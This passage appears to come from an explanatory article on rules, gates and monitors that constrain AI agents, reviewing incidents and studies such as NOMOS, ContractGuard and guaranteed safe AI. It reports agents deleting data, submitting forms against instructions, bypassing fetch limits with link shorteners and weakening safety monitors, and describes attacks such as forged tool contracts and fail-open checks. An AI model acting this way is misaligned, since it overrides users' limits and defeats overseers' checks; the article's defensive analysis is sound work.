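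Adding "do not submit forms" to the prompt might not have been enough. Fortune describes another case from the same report, in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic also points out that users give agents vague tasks every day, so it can't rely on clear instructions alone. It has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

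### Who had the right rule beforehand?

Yue had stated the right rule in advance, and the freeze on Lemkin's project was in place before the deletion, but no software enforced either one. These two cases are the best evidence that a gate would have helped. The invariants that researchers wrote for past DeFi thefts are weaker evidence, because it is easy to name the missing rule after an accident.

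The PocketOS case is less clear-cut. The rule about git commands was too narrow, and Crane says he didn't know that his token could delete anything, so he might not have thought to write a rule about it. But Railway had already recognised the danger, since it had built the 48-hour delay for its website. The police tip is the weakest case for declared rules. Anthropic had written a sensible list of bans for an agent on the open web, but it left out the action that caused the trouble.

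Gates could have stopped three of these four incidents, but well-known incidents probably make simple rules look more effective than they are. People quickly notice a missing database or an empty inbox and complain in public, while harm that leaves nothing missing can stay hidden for months or forever. These cases also don't show how often the same rules would interrupt ordinary work, and the general approval rules tested on recorded attacks raised many false alarms.

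### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

A monitor also has to keep working when an agent looks for a way around it. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. In some of these cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits in the web-fetching tool itself.

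In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, which shows why a monitor must run where the agent can't change it. This problem may be fairly new. An earlier version of *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, listed 44 cases. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs.

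An agent can do damage without intending any of this. The token at PocketOS gave access to everything in the Railway account, so if the company had kept a monitor there, the agent could have deleted it by mistake along with the database. A monitor therefore needs its own credentials and storage, and rules that the agent's software can't rewrite. If Yue's explanation is right, her instruction didn't meet the last requirement, because it was part of the conversation that OpenClaw shortened.

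## What do written rules leave out?

The false police tip got past Anthropic's list of bans because the list did not cover submitting a form. This is a specification gap, a difference between what the written rules forbid and what the rule writers wanted to prevent. Studies of AI agents have found such gaps where harm depends on the meaning of a text, where a tool doesn't match its description, where permitted steps add up to harm, and where the rule writers missed something. Each kind of gap has at least a partial remedy, but the remedy usually blocks more legitimate work or requires people to trust something new.

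### Harm that depends on meaning

A gate can check an email's recipient against a list, but it can't detect deception from the form of the call. Barke and Murali note that programmers can write formal rules against some social harms, such as breaches of privacy, but not all. Their example of a rule that can't be formalized is a ban on graphic images, because what counts as graphic depends on the culture.

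In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a system that turns written policies into gates and test it on AgentDojo's planted attacks. One attack told a travel-planning agent to recommend a particular hotel. It succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts because the agent put the recommendation in its answer, so there was no tool call to block. In another case, an agent emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address that the user had named for a different message. The gate allowed the email because it checked only whether the user had named the address.

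A second model can judge the text instead. Barke and Murali argue that language models have made it easy to check conditions written in ordinary language, such as "busy intersection" or "rotten food", but that the results are hard to trust. The right answer also depends on context, since traffic that is heavy for 2 a.m. would be light for rush hour. They suggest recording how such conditions relate, for example that rotten food is never safe to eat. Software could then detect that a model had judged the same food both rotten and safe, but it could not determine which judgement was wrong. They know of no general framework for this.

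Model judges also make mistakes that code would avoid. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 159 tool calls that a handwritten checker had already classified, and its verdicts differed from the checker's on 77. In 30 of those cases, the recorded facts showed that the model was wrong. For instance, it classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as past a 24-hour deadline for cancellation. Another 43 differences were about how to read the policy, such as whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes. The sample deliberately included many violations, and the model is more than a year old, so a current model might do better on ordinary calls.

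### Tools that don't match their descriptions

Some gates protect an agent by hiding dangerous tools from it. Risk-Aware Causal Gating finds the most efficient series of tool calls that reaches the user's goal and shows the agent only the next tool in the series. It also hides a high-risk tool until the agent has the necessary authorisation. If the task is to summarise a document, a planted instruction to send an email fails because the agent has no email tool to call.

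The gate relies on a contract for each tool, which lists what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) tests what an attacker can achieve by falsifying these contracts. When the goal was to produce a summary, labelling the email tool as low-risk did not make the gate offer it to the agent, because sending an email did not help produce a summary. But if the attacker also listed the summary as something the email tool produces, with no preparation needed, the tool appeared to be the easiest way to reach the goal and the gate offered it. This worked for all eight high-risk tools in the test.

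Their remedy, ContractGuard, adds three checks. (It is unrelated to the 2019 monitor for smart contracts with the same name.)

1. It accepts a contract only with a trusted signature. Otherwise it uses a trusted copy, or removes the tool if there is none.
2. It compares the contract with the trusted copy and corrects any differences.
3. After the tool has run, it discards any result that the contract doesn't list.

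The table shows how often three attacks succeeded as the researchers added the checks one by one:

| Attack | No check | Check 1 | Checks 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged contract without a trusted signature | 100 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed contract that lets a tool grant an authorisation it shouldn't | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| Honest contract, but the tool does something else | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 0 |

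Iyer and Suresh Babu then tried all 256 combinations of changes that their attacker model allowed for each high-risk tool, and none got past all three checks. An earlier design had failed this test because an attacker could keep the trusted signature and delete the list of required authorisations. The tools were simulated, so the result covers only the kinds of tampering the researchers modelled.

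The third check has a serious limitation, which Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge. It runs after the tool does, so if a tool with an accurate-looking contract has already deleted a file or transferred money, the check can't undo that. It only keeps the false result out of the gate's records, where that result could have unlocked further tools. For irreversible actions, they recommend adding a trial run, a restricted environment or confirmation by a person.

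ContractGuard also depends entirely on the trusted copies. If an attacker replaces one, the system will change genuine contracts to match the forgery. A mistake in a trusted copy would have a similar effect. Still, protecting one signed list is easier than trusting every tool supplier.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

The gate judges risk one tool at a time, so a chain of individually safe tools can still do harm, and ContractGuard doesn't address this. In Barke and Murali's examples, an agent might schedule two meetings that are each valid but overlap, or pass private information through several steps until it reaches someone who shouldn't have it. Like Agent-C, the monitors they propose would check each new action against everything that came before.

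A rule that meetings must fall within office hours allows one meeting from 2:00 to 3:00 and another from 2:30 to 3:30, even though they overlap. To catch the conflict, the monitor needs a rule against overlapping meetings, which is easy to check once somebody has written it. Budgets and calendars are the easy cases because people already know that purchases add up and meetings can clash.

Yu and colleagues describe how two steps that are acceptable on their own can combine to defeat their banking rule, which is easy to overlook. The rule lets the agent pay anyone whom the user has named or who already appears in the account's history. If a stranger sends the user an unrequested payment, the stranger enters that history, and the rule would then let the agent pay them. AgentDojo's attacks can't create transactions, so the tests don't show how often this would work. A stricter rule could count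 only accounts that the user has paid before, or ask the user to confirm.

Another option is to forbid everything that the rules don't expressly allow. Barke and Murali imagine a rule about how an agent answers emails. An agent that reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a proper reply obeys the rule, because the rule doesn't mention passwords. If the agent may only read and answer emails, the monitor can block the leak as an unlisted action. But it would still miss a password in the reply itself.

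Whether agents have broken a rule can depend on how the software records their steps. Suppose a rule requires an agent to release a file before another agent can take it, and an agent holding a file hands the work to a helper. The same work complies with the rule if the software logs the release when the helper starts, but breaks it if the software logs the release when the helper finishes.

### From a written policy to working rules

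Many companies already have written policies, but translating them into rules for a gate creates new gaps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* covers a benchmark in which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning.

NOMOS gives the model less freedom. A person first prepares a fixed list of conditions, such as "the user has confirmed". The model then matches each sentence of the policy to a condition and to the tools it should govern. It does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that most attempts produced. Ordinary code also checks whether each rule can work.

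Of 79 candidate rules for an airline, 29 had a structural defect, as did 7 of 53 for a shop. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so the agent could never have served any customer. After repairs and the removal of duplicates, ten rules remained for the airline and five for the shop.

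A rule can also be enforced exactly as written and still be wrong. A phone company's policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a rule against requesting payment *while* a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

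The finished rules reduced the share of the agent's changes that broke policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the shop. These figures are more informative than Agent-C's perfect scores because the researchers measured violations with handwritten rules separate from the ones the gate enforced.

Even so, the separate rules also had gaps, and NOMOS gives no warning when it misses a clause. Of the 40 violations left in the shop, 21 were refunds to the wrong card or exchanges of an item for itself, which the gate had no rules against. The handwritten rules had also missed all 21, so the shop's rate appeared to be 3.3 per cent until a comparison with Claude's judgements revealed the problem.

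The rules can also be expensive for legitimate users. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each type of work:

| Tasks | Successful attacks, without → with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5 → 0 per cent | 79.2 → 70.8 per cent |
| Travel | 10.0 → 3.6 per cent | 75.0 → 70.0 per cent |
| Office work | 7.3 → 0 per cent | 87.5 → 65.0 per cent |
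| Workplace chat | 70.5 → 0 per cent | 90.5 → 14.3 per cent |

The most important rule lets the agent act only on people, accounts and links that the user has named. In workplace chat, a user might ask for a summary of the article that a colleague posted. The agent finds that link by reading messages, just as it would find an attacker's link, and the rule provides no way to distinguish the two.

### Checks that cover too little

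In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for missing checks in 40 popular open-source agent programs. They examined 496 places where a program calls a language model and acts on its output. The code around these places contained 5,017 constraints, such as length limits and lists of permitted tools.

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so the researchers needed an independent list of constraints to compare the code against. One AI agent described what each place in the code was for, without mentioning the existing checks. A second agent, given only this description, listed the constraints that the purpose required. Other agents extracted the existing constraints and compared the two lists, and human reviewers checked the results.

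In 82 per cent of the places, code checked something both before and after the model's answer. Only 5.3 per cent met every expected constraint, and the median place met a third of them. The programs often checked whether an answer had the right format, but less often checked whether the proposed action was one the agent had been offered.

Some programs check actions against a policy but can carry them out without the check's approval, a flaw that a better policy would not fix. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check in which a model decides whether a tool call obeys a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the call. In Skyvern, which operates websites for its users, a policy check correctly refused a click in every run, but the code that carried out the click never read the decision.

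The figure of 5.3 per cent overstates the danger, because most of the gaps were harmless. Of 1,697 gaps, 290 were exploitable, and in 114 of those the missing constraint would have stopped or limited the attack. These 114 came from 60 underlying flaws, and Weng and colleagues triggered 38 of them. Small code changes stopped the original attack in all 38 cases, but 15 of the repairs were partial, some because a complete repair would have needed a judgement about meaning.

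The list of expected constraints came from an AI model and its reviewers, and other people might have written a different one. Comparing the rules with such a list can therefore reveal missing constraints, but it can't prove that the rules are complete. It is probably still the most practical test available, since any team can ask someone who hasn't seen the rules to write their own list.

Adding more rules won't completely solve the problem either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gates on AI agents. Going by its title, any finite set of rules will fail to approve some safe programs. A gate could still refuse whatever it can't certify, but it would then block those safe programs too.

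### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to write rules about outcomes instead of listing forbidden actions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose systems with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
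- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. An ordinary gate might compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. The system they hope for would instead prove that

Pr(harm | order, world model) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is a small risk that people have agreed to accept. In principle, this also covers harmful combinations, because a world model can predict the effect of a whole series of steps. But someone still has to define harm, and an error in the world model can make the proof worthless.

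Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for the most serious threats. Engineers used formal verification on the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Verification could rule out design errors in that system, but it couldn't guarantee a safe landing. Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that the manufacturer followed it.

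Supporters reply that engineers can design new systems with proof in mind, so nobody has to verify every possible system. A cautious world model also doesn't need to predict everything. For example, the DNA machine could refuse any order it can't show to be safe, though with current knowledge of biology that might mean refusing almost every new sequence. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using formal verification alongside other methods but thinks many papers claim far too much for it.

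*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but acknowledges that suitable world models are still hard to build. It also suggests moving some of what an AI system has learned into code that a prover can check. This can work only for certain kinds of knowledge. For example, a physicist can write a program that steers a rocket, but not one that reproduces how they recognise their mother.

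*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models from experience, in a form that software can analyse, and correct them when they are wrong. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error. That would partly answer the critics, because a proof could allow for a known error. But the error may be much larger in new situations than in the familiar ones where it was measured. The paper also presents its proposal as a vision that has yet to be fully built. *Containment Verification* (2026) seeks guarantees that hold even if the AI model itself has the wrong goals.

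The largest practical effort has changed direction. Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple led at the British government research agency ARIA, had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA (2025) explained in November 2025 that it had stopped selecting a team shortly before applications closed, because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of these capabilities soon. That expectation seems reasonable for proofs, since Trail of Bits' agents have already written some for Miden. It is much less clear that general progress will supply accurate models of the physical and social world.

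According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is putting more effort into its software tools and will probably apply them first to cybersecurity and microelectronics. These are sensible places to start because software and circuits are much easier to describe exactly than people or viruses. But success there would not settle the main disagreement, because proving that a chip multiplies correctly doesn't require defining harm to people.
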